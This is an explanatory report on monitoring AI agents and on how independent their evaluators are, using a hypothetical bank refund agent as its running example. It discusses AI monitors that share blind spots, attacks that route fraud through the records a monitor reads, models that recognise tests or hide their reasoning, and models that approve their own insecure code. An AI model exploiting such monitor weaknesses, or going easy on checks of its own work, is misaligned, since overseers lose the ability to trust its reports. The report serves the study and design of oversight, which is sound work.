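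A hospital could count its own disagreements, and some already do this by hand, but the national comparison helps it interpret them. If agreement falls at one hospital while the national rate holds steady, the cause is probably local. Fornell's *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* lists new equipment, scanning procedures and patients as changes that can affect performance. If agreement falls everywhere after an update, the product is more likely the cause. A similar comparison could have helped Epic's customers when the company's first sepsis model performed worse than advertised.

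Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because the radiologist may be wrong or the language model may misread the report. ACR therefore calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth". A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when a condition is rare. If 2% of scans show bleeding, an AI that never reports any would still agree with accurate radiologists 98% of the time. Hospitals need to look at the disagreements as well as the overall rate.

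Rising agreement between radiologists and an AI system can be a bad sign if the radiologists have started to follow the AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a retrospective feasibility study at two NHS trusts, found that agreement between people and chest X-ray software stayed level at one site and rose over three months at the other. The software's results were mostly stable, so the change may have come from the people.

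ACR can't use the registry to stop a faulty product, because the comparisons arrive after doctors have read the scans. Sites also have to volunteer and pay fees, from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest, plus $500 for those new to ACR's registries. The hospitals that most need monitoring may be the least likely to join. In its descriptions of Assess-AI, ACR explains the method but doesn't report how many failures the registry has caught, so Assess-AI is better evidence that shared monitoring is feasible than that it makes patients safer.

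ACR now wants to check whether facilities act on this kind of information. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that 10 pilot sites will begin a new accreditation scheme in early 2027. The scheme will cover testing before use, staff training and continuous monitoring. ACR's practice guidance already tells facilities to set "stop rules", which are conditions, decided in advance, for switching off an AI tool. The bank could set one too, such as suspending the agent's refunds if the ledger shows more than 20 wrong payments in a day.

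### What each stage reveals

| | Tests before release | Monitoring in production |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Can draw them out with the safeguards off | Reveals them only when someone uses them |
| Rare faults | After n clean independent tests, puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate | Can find them among millions of conversations, if the monitor recognises them |
| Changes over time | Misses them unless someone repeats the test | Can reveal drift and the effects of updates, given a reliable baseline |
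| Effects on people | Simulates them, or predicts them from limited trials | Can reveal wrong payments, complaints and abandoned claims |
| Preventing harm | Can delay or change the release | Can block an action, or limit repeats if the review comes later |
| Common blind spots | Uses that nobody thought to test, and models that recognise a test | Harm that looks normal, and activity outside the logs |

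The bank can use pre-release testing and production monitoring to check each other. When a reviewer confirms a new fault, such as the double refunds, the engineers can add it to the tests that every later version of the agent must pass. The bank can also compare the rate of wrong refunds in testing with the rate in production. If 3,000 test conversations without a wrong refund put the upper limit at 0.1%, but the ledger shows a rate of 0.3%, then either the test customers were unlike the real ones or the agent has changed since the test. The bank should find out which before it relies on that testing firm's next report.

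## Can one AI system be trusted to watch another?

One AI system can usefully watch another, but it adds less protection than it seems to if both tend to make the same mistakes. The bank has little choice but to use an AI monitor. At three minutes each, a day's 100,000 conversations would take people 5,000 hours to read, which would require roughly 700 full-time reviewers. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of sessions by the company's internal coding agents in five months and sent people only about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them triggered by staff testing the monitor.

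People also pay less attention to small decisions. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 97% of the individual actions the agent asked about but rejected 39% of its overall plans. This is a reason to leave small decisions to software and reserve human review for large ones.

### A separate company with the same model

A monitor is legally independent if the company whose AI it watches doesn't control the company selling it. It is technically independent if it doesn't tend to fail on the same cases as that AI. A monitor can easily be legally independent without being technically independent, because a vendor that doesn't train its own models has to get one from another developer, possibly the company whose AI it is monitoring.

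Many tools use a "judge", a language model that grades another system's output. Openlayer, which sells testing and monitoring tools, lets customers choose a judge from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other providers. Databricks, a data company, warns that its judges may use outside services, including OpenAI models run by Microsoft. *Supported Models*, part of the documentation for the open-source tool MLflow, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the default judge outside Databricks. If the bank's agent runs on a GPT model and nobody changes that setting, the judge will come from the same model family as the agent, even though the tool is separate. Even METR relied on an OpenAI model to read the records when it investigated OpenAI's agents.

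The reverse is also possible. The bank's own engineers wrote the check that compares each refund with the ledger, so it isn't legally independent of the bank. But the check uses a database lookup and no language model, so whatever causes the agent to make mistakes is unlikely to affect it.

### When both checks miss the same case

The agent's safety training is one check, because it should make the agent refuse harmful requests, and the monitor is a second. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful cases. How many cases get past both depends on r, the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks always miss the same cases.

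For two checks with the same miss rate p, r is the share of cases that both miss, minus p², divided by p(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

share that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09r. The bank has about 10 harmful conversations a day, so collecting 1,000 would take about 100 days.

| Correlation of misses (r) | Share that both miss | Out of 1,000 harmful conversations |
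|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.16 | 2.4% | 24 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 45 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the monitor cuts the number of harmful conversations that get through from 100 to 55. That reduction is useful, but a bank that assumed the two checks were independent would have expected only 10 to get through.

### Evidence from answering and grading questions

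Three of the correlations in the table come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

By a related formula, a panel of n judges with average correlation r is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge was right more often than the panel.

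People also disagree about many of these items, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. A clear rule about refunds might produce fewer shared mistakes, but this would need to be measured.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models using two large sets of multiple-choice answers and a set of ratings of how well CVs matched jobs. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one multiple-choice set, compared with a third by chance, and 42% of the time in the other, compared with 13% by chance. These percentages can't go into the formula above because they measure how often two wrong models agree, not how often both are wrong.

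After adjusting for other features, models from the same company agreed more often, by about two percentage points in one set and seven in the other. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies. In the oddest case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two, so a buyer comparing company names would have thought them independent.

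These shared mistakes also affect grading. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because models similar to a good judge tend to be good themselves, but after controlling for accuracy, similarity and marks still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% compared with 51%).

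Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. If that continues, finding a technically independent monitor will get harder as agents improve.

### Do judges favour their relatives?

A judge can share a model's mistakes without being lenient towards it, so researchers have tested leniency separately. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges, each from a different model family, choose the better of two answers 9,312 times. Although no judge graded its own answers, each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three. Familiarity may explain part of this effect, because wording from their own family was more predictable to the judges, and adjusting for this shrank the effect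 by 61%.

In the same experiment, judges changed their verdict 55% of the time when the two answers swapped places. A bank worried about bias between related models should worry at least as much about verdicts that depend on the order of the answers.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every AI judge in a medical test ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so a vendor's promise of "blind" grading doesn't solve the problem.

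However, *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges passing more answers from their own model family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested answers from three families, two of which also served as judges, and found no significant family preference. Leniency towards a judge's own family therefore seems real but dependent on the task, and it is often modest where it appears. There is stronger evidence that models share mistakes.

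### Evidence from watching agents

Those results all concern answering or grading questions. There is less evidence about models that watch agents act, and it suggests somewhat different problems.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked 10 models to rate actions such as changing code or forwarding an email. A model rated each action either in a new conversation or by continuing the conversation where the action appeared as its own. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when they continued the same conversation. In another, ratings made in a new conversation separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.89 when a model wrote and rated the code in the same response.

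Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to come from continuing the same conversation. The bias mostly disappeared when a model rated another model's code.

These results are fairly reassuring for a monitor that runs on the same model as the agent but reads each action afresh, as a separate product normally would. They are evidence against the cheaper design of asking the agent whether its last action was safe. However, the tasks were short and simple, and the experiment didn't test whether the agent and a fresh copy of it would miss the same unusual fraud.

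When AI monitors approve payments, the evidence a monitor reads may matter more than the model it uses. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) created 12 monitors by running four small models on each of three records: a supplier's invoice, the company's own file on the supplier, and the supplier's website. Every attack that reliably got a monitor to approve a fraudulent payment worked through one of these records and affected only the monitors that read it. Zanolini therefore counts three monitors that read the same document as one.

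In these tests, the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4% of correct payments. A rule that required approvals based on at least two different records blocked 0.9% and was equally safe. The payments were artificial, and neither rule would stop a dishonest employee's payment request if it matched every record. For the bank, this would mean having one monitor read the customer's receipt and another read the shop's transaction record before paying for a second model to reread the receipt.

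### Making the second check count

Switching the monitor to a different model family is easy when the product offers a choice. It probably removes some shared mistakes and leniency, though Kohli's seven families still shared many errors. It can also reduce accuracy. If the two checks have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and their misses have correlation r, the share of cases that both miss is p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). If the first check misses 10% of cases, adding a related monitor that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, leaves 5.5% missed by both. Adding an unrelated monitor that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.3, leaves 5.6%. The bank should therefore pick a different family only if the monitor is also good at the job.

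Using fixed rules alongside AI judgement increases independence by a larger amount. In Zanolini's worst case, no way of combining the 12 AI monitors would have been safe while letting every correct payment through. Adding a simple program that compared the payment's details with the company's records solved this for the attacks tested, but such a program can check only what someone can write down precisely.

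People can check a sample of the monitor's decisions, as long as the sample includes conversations it passed. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a test of how well AI agents follow banking conduct rules, used two AI judges from different model families to label 3,120 episodes. The agent broke a rule in 287 of these. The judges agreed that the agent's message denied what it had just done in 26% of the 287, but the less strict judge alone put the figure at 41%. The author then labelled 100 episodes without seeing the judges' verdicts, half of them flagged by at least one judge and half by neither.

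Human reviewers may share some of an AI monitor's blind spots. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor let through, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Random samples also usually miss the rare harms that matter most.

The best way to measure a monitor is to test it on planted harmful cases. Suppose the bank runs 200 planted conversations past two monitors, and each misses 20. If 11 of those misses are shared, 5.5% of the conversations got past both, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.5. The bank has then measured technical independence without knowing how anyone trained the models. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 11 shared misses, and the true rate of shared misses could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%.

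Somebody other than the monitor's maker should write some of the test cases and keep them secret. Apollo Research did this for Anthropic in a two-week pilot, inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic improved its monitor using one set, and Apollo retested it with another set that Anthropic never received. On retesting, the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is better evidence of general improvement than a retest on familiar questions, as in SecureBio's check of OpenAI's fix.

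Anthropic warns that the 7% figure doesn't apply to real traffic, and its monitor had earlier missed 17% of a small set of real cases. The bank should therefore include its agent's own past mistakes among the planted cases. If the agent also rates its own work, the test needs new actions by that agent, because Khullar and colleagues found that a model can appear excellent at rating code when tested on another model's code but do worse when rating its own code.

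### What only the developer can read

A developer can fairly reply that its own monitor, whatever its blind spots, has better evidence than an outsider's. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Outside platforms often can't get the full reasoning, and they lack access to the model's activations, which a developer could scan for signs of deception. METR's exercise inside Anthropic, where the monitors couldn't read the researcher's notes, also supports this argument.

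OpenAI warns that this advantage may not last. More evidence can also make a monitor worse. Anthropic used another Claude model to monitor its coding agent, and the monitor did worse on a test of overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic thinks this is partly because the longer record was harder to read.

Anthropic considers the two approaches complementary. Reading the reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind an innocent-looking action, while checking the action can catch a model that hides its reasoning. The bank can't read the model's reasoning, so it should accept the developer's monitoring if offered and spend its own money on checks that use different evidence. The ledger lookup should come first, because nothing a customer or an agent writes in a conversation can change the ledger. An outside AI monitor is more useful for questions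 the ledger can't answer, such as whether the agent misled someone about a loan.

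## What makes an overseer independent?

The people who check AI systems often have shares, friendships or career hopes that could influence their judgment, so their independence depends mostly on money, careers and control.

Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if no one's interests influence how they judge the evidence. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would have no reason to doubt their independence. An auditor whose brother heads the AI team at the bank being audited may still be fair, but the bank's customers can't know that. Another auditor with no ties to the bank may look independent but not be, because they secretly hope to work there.

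Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so independence rules mostly concern circumstances that outsiders can see. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of the evaluators, reports that METR's policy does the same. Under the policy, staff are to write down the full details of any conflict of interest and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less.

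Independence comes in degrees, and an assessment can be useful without much of it. CDT (2025), a US advocacy group, notes that a highly specific inquiry may have the lowest level of independence and still produce findings worth acting on. For example, the bank's own reviewer found 40 double refunds. Independence matters more when a regulator or a customer has to rely on the result.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys the different ways that fields such as finance, health and the environment have arranged outside audits. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable, and that much depends on the institutions around the audits.

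The conditions in the table come mostly from Brundage and colleagues and from the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies.

| Condition | What it prevents | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| No stake in the result | The overseer gains from a good report | Shareholdings, donors and payment terms |
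| No control by the company under assessment | The company overrules or starves the overseer | Owners, board members and share of income from each client |
| Freedom to set scope and methods | The company permits only tests it will pass | The contract, and a list of tests it refused |
| Freedom to publish | Bad results disappear | Redaction terms, and a note of what the company removed |
| Limits on staff movement | Evaluators go easy on old colleagues or a future employer | Job histories with dates |
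| Disclosure of ties | Readers trust a report they would otherwise have doubted | A public register, compared with other records |
| Competence | An honest overseer misses the fault | Performance on planted faults, and whether others can repeat the work |
| A check on the overseer | Poor or biased work continues for years | Inspection reports, and cases where an overseer lost its accreditation |

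### Money and control

The simplest rule is that people who judge a company should not own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues apply this rule to the lead auditors of a frontier developer, and would let other team members hold shares if they disclose them. A total ban would exclude many experts, who often hold shares from earlier jobs and can't quickly sell their stakes in private companies.

An audit firm can also depend too heavily on one client. Other fields typically set the threshold for concern at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but frontier AI may have too few companies for auditors to stay below that. The evaluator Transluce names seven AI developers in its conflict-of-interest policy. A firm whose only clients were those seven, all paying equal fees, would get 14.3% of its income from each, or 16.7% if one left. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may need to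 be higher for AI, or that firms could take on clients outside frontier AI.

Evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings. An evaluator on a fixed fee may still want the company to hire it again, and one that charges nothing may still need the company to give it access. A member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes in the discussion under *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that Redwood mostly avoids this pressure because it could survive without official relationships with developers. METR has less freedom because it can't examine a company's internal models without the company's cooperation.

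A competitor's influence is easier to overlook. AEF-1, the Forum's standard for evaluations, bars the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this wording would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator of Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake OpenAI held. In a somewhat similar real case, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that one of its embedded assessors would be Goodfire, which Anthropic had invested in in April 2025. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Any bias would presumably be against OpenAI, which chose Goodfire anyway.

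Bak-Coleman cites a rule from two American heart associations that would suit such cases. A guideline panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

### Scope, methods and publication

An auditor with no financial ties to a company can still produce a misleading report if the company decides what the auditor examines. The bank could ask an honest firm to test its agent only on refund requests under $20, then advertise the clean result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria for failure, and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. Companies could still correct factual errors, but the auditor would document their comments and, where appropriate, include them in the final record.

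Auditors can also register their plans before they see any results. This protects readers from an auditor's own bias, such as a preference for whichever measure gives the most striking number.

An evaluator's freedom to choose its methods also depends on keeping the test questions private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that readers will otherwise struggle to trust the evaluator's independence and its results.

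Two METR reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms of publication can vary. The earlier one, from October 2026, was a fairly light review of part of Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their work. That is good evidence about this review, but a veto makes published reviews a biased sample, because readers never see the ones a company blocks.

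METR had better terms for its later review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed more of METR's evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers.

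An evaluator can be free to state its conclusion but unable to show readers the evidence for it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they must take on trust. The Forum's letter asks for redactions to be time-limited and made only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic's redactions might well have met that test.

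### Former and future employees

AEF-1 asks whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the company being evaluated or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator could resign from the company one week, start evaluating it the next, and truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before a paper's submission.

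Bak-Coleman gives examples from published evaluations. In one, a person who worked on METR's October assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, which was literally correct. Bak-Coleman links to METR's disclosures for this case, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. In another, a former OpenAI employee joined METR and was credited for evaluations and infrastructure in the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

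The prospect of a future job at the company seems to threaten an evaluator's independence more than a past job there. Former employees may feel loyal to old colleagues, or resent them, but the company can no longer change what it paid them. It can still improve or withdraw a job offer after seeing a draft report. A sensible rule would require evaluators to disclose any job talks immediately and leave the project if the talks continue.

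Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, in either direction. They accept that long periods may be impractical because there are so few experts, and suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task under a lead auditor without such ties. They acknowledge the risk of appointing a lead auditor who approves whatever the subcontractor writes, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

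### Competence and a check on the overseer

Independence is only useful if the auditor can recognise a failing safeguard. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors of frontier AI need deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialist knowledge for subjects such as biological weapons. Few organisations have all of this expertise, so the researchers suggest that a large professional services firm could team up with specialists, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole report.

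Buyers will have trouble judging these skills. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, which is why some supporters of assurance want to turn it into a profession. Qualifications would help somewhat, but the bank could learn more by planting ten known faults in a copy of its agent and counting how many each firm finds.

Somebody also has to check the overseers' work. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could write standards, certify auditors, inspect their audits and revoke their credentials. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and help fund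 them.

For now, evaluators largely write their own rules. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which issued the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Bak-Coleman complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages without engaging with the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that around a third of its 39 references are self-citations. The people who know a new field usually write its first standards, but an outside board would have had less reason to leave AEF-1's gap over future jobs, which are a concern for the evaluators' own staff.

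### Free tokens and employees' donations

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the units in which developers charge for use of their models.

Tokens for testing a developer's model are a form of access, and it would be odd to charge an evaluator for each question. Tokens for ordinary engineering are closer to a donation because they replace something METR would otherwise buy. If an evaluator spends $10 million of donated money a year and uses another $2 million worth of free tokens, a sixth of its resources come from developers. If one company provided all the tokens, its share would be above the 15% benchmark for an auditor. METR could largely settle the matter by publishing the value of the tokens it gets from each developer, separating testing from other uses.

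METR also refuses donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction, but Transluce accepts them. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. The companies themselves gave nothing, and the donors attached no restrictions.

If Anthropic were a client, 32% would be more than twice the looser benchmark. Anthropic's employees would find it harder than the company would to threaten Transluce over a bad report. But they may still own shares whose value a bad report could reduce, and Transluce would presumably like them to donate again. The policy counts only people who worked for a developer when they donated, so the true share from people with ties to developers may be higher.

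Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and says it will disclose donations from the developer's employees alongside its findings. Sceptical readers may still discount a favourable report on Anthropic, but they can do so only because Transluce published the donation figure. METR's ban protects independence better, provided METR can raise enough money elsewhere.

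### A secret funder and a new owner

Epoch AI, a research group, published a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership earlier, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

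This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Good benchmarks cost money, and developers are natural customers for them. The more serious faults were the secrecy and the lack of a written promise about training. As a remedy, Epoch planned a set of problems that OpenAI could not see. If a model does much better on problems its developer has seen than on equally hard problems the developer hasn't seen, readers should distrust the higher score.

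An evaluator can also lose its independence when an AI developer buys it. In 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools that companies use to test their AI applications for security flaws. Suppose the bank uses Promptfoo to test an agent built on an OpenAI model. After the sale, the tests come from the model's developer instead of a third party, though the software may be the same. If the agent runs on a Claude model, the tests come from a competitor of the model's developer.

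The old results don't become wrong, but there is a danger in later decisions about which attacks to add and which flaws to publicise first. Promptfoo's core software is open source, so outsiders can inspect the tests and keep using an older copy. The bank could also insist on contracts that require testing vendors to give notice of any sale to a developer and let the bank leave without a penalty.

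### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees and may have legal powers that a non-profit lacks. But ministers can cut its budget or replace its head, and they may want the country's AI companies to succeed. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* classes the UK AI Security Institute as a second party, alongside OpenAI's network of outside testers.

The US institute, CAISI, has an openly political task as well as a technical one. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute and told it to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI's engineers can still measure a model accurately, but foreign governments have grounds to worry about which models the institute tests and which results it publicises.

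Published methods would help with the measurements, and a fixed timetable for tests and reports would make it harder for ministers to delay bad news. The best check would be for another country's institute to test the same model and publish its own results, because the two governments are less likely to want the same answer.

### The dispute over effective altruism

Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the movement's donors have funded much of the research on AI safety. In September 2026, ties to the movement became a political problem for evaluators while AI companies were deciding which evaluators to give access.

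*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics singled out people at METR, among others, for their ties to effective altruism and to the companies whose models they assess. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, is married to one of the outsiders who led the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

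METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The date helps, but people usually discuss a board seat before they take it, so knowing when those discussions began would be more useful. Many conflict rules would be hard to apply to this case. Transluce's minimum rule, for example, covers a spouse's significant financial interest in a developer, which might not include a seat on a nonprofit's board.

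Bak-Coleman makes a broader case against the 12 organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities set up evaluation groups, and staff move between all three. The chief executive of one of these groups, Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI, for a philanthropic fund connected to effective altruism and for research centres supported by the movement's donors. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if evaluators of BP and Shell had similar ties to those companies. The criticism concerns the structure and how the public sees it, regardless of any individual's intentions.

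The argument is strong on the appearance of independence. Someone who learned that 38% of an evaluator's revenue came from employees of two AI companies could reasonably trust that evaluator less. The argument is weaker on independence in fact, because Bak-Coleman maps connections without showing that any of them changed a finding. The oil comparison also fits some groups better than others. METR, for example, refuses money from AI companies and donations from their employees, although its donors may have AI investments that readers don't know about.

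The two complaints against evaluators also imply opposite errors. An evaluator who is too friendly with the companies would tend to understate the danger, while one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe would tend to overstate it. These biases won't necessarily cancel out, because a group might exaggerate the risk from AI in general and still go easy on a company whose staff it likes. METR's Frontier Risk Report fits neither complaint neatly, since it exposed weak monitors at Anthropic but also put an upper limit on the danger.

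### Experts with ties

AI companies and safety officials defend the evaluators by saying that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well placed to judge what a model can do. This is largely true. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where its developer might have cut corners, while an accountant with no ties to the industry would need years to learn this.

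Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. These reviewers would have plenty of expertise. They would also have a reason to find fault and a chance to learn a competitor's secrets.

A better approach is to separate the jobs within an evaluation. A former employee of the developer can design attacks on the bank's agent, because a successful attack is easy to confirm whoever designed it. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable takes judgement that a reader can't easily check, so the person who decides should have the fewest ties. Similarly, the heart associations let experts with conflicts of interest speak but not vote.

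Using several evaluators also helps, as long as they differ. The Forum's letter calls on companies to embed more than one organisation and let them report their disagreements. Evaluators that share the same donors and former employers may miss the same things, as related AI models do. A university laboratory, a security firm and a non-profit funded by AI company employees would probably share fewer blind spots than three non-profits funded that way.

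Only some of the conditions for independence reduce the available expertise. Long cooling-off periods and bans on shareholders shrink an already small pool of experts, so exceptions to them may be worth making. An evaluator loses no expertise by publishing its donors, the value of its free tokens and its staff's discussions about new jobs, or by insisting on the right to say what a company has redacted, so the shortage of experts doesn't justify dropping these conditions.

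## Who should choose and pay the overseer?

A company under assessment should not both choose and pay its overseer, because an overseer that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment on pollution audits, and nobody has run a comparable one in AI. Every alternative also has biases.

Suppose the bank pays an audit firm $200,000 a year to check its agent. If the firm reports a serious fault, it may lose the next five audits, worth $1 million. It risks much less by calling the fault "an area for improvement". This matters even if the firm's partners are honest, because they only have to give their client the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

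A client's freedom to choose its auditor can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a bank's AI system has a fault that any competent firm has a 30% chance of missing. If the bank hires one firm, it has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it quietly hires three and publishes only the best report, that chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, assuming the firms' misses are independent. A bank that already knows which firm is lenient can hire only that one.

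Careful auditors also charge more than careless ones. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible audit market would stop careless firms from undercutting those that do the work properly. The author has an obvious interest in this, but pollution auditors in India were undercutting one another in this way.

### 473 factories in Gujarat

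In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

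In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe how badly this arrangement worked and how they tried to fix it. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but auditing a textile factory, the most common type of plant, should have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

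The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. In the reformed system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings were more accurate, as judged by these repeat readings, earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

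Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The table compares the two groups. "Just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Plant hired its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
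| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but back-checks showed that 59% did. The reform removed most of the false reports, but assigned auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. They reported more honestly on plants assigned to them than on plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting better auditors.

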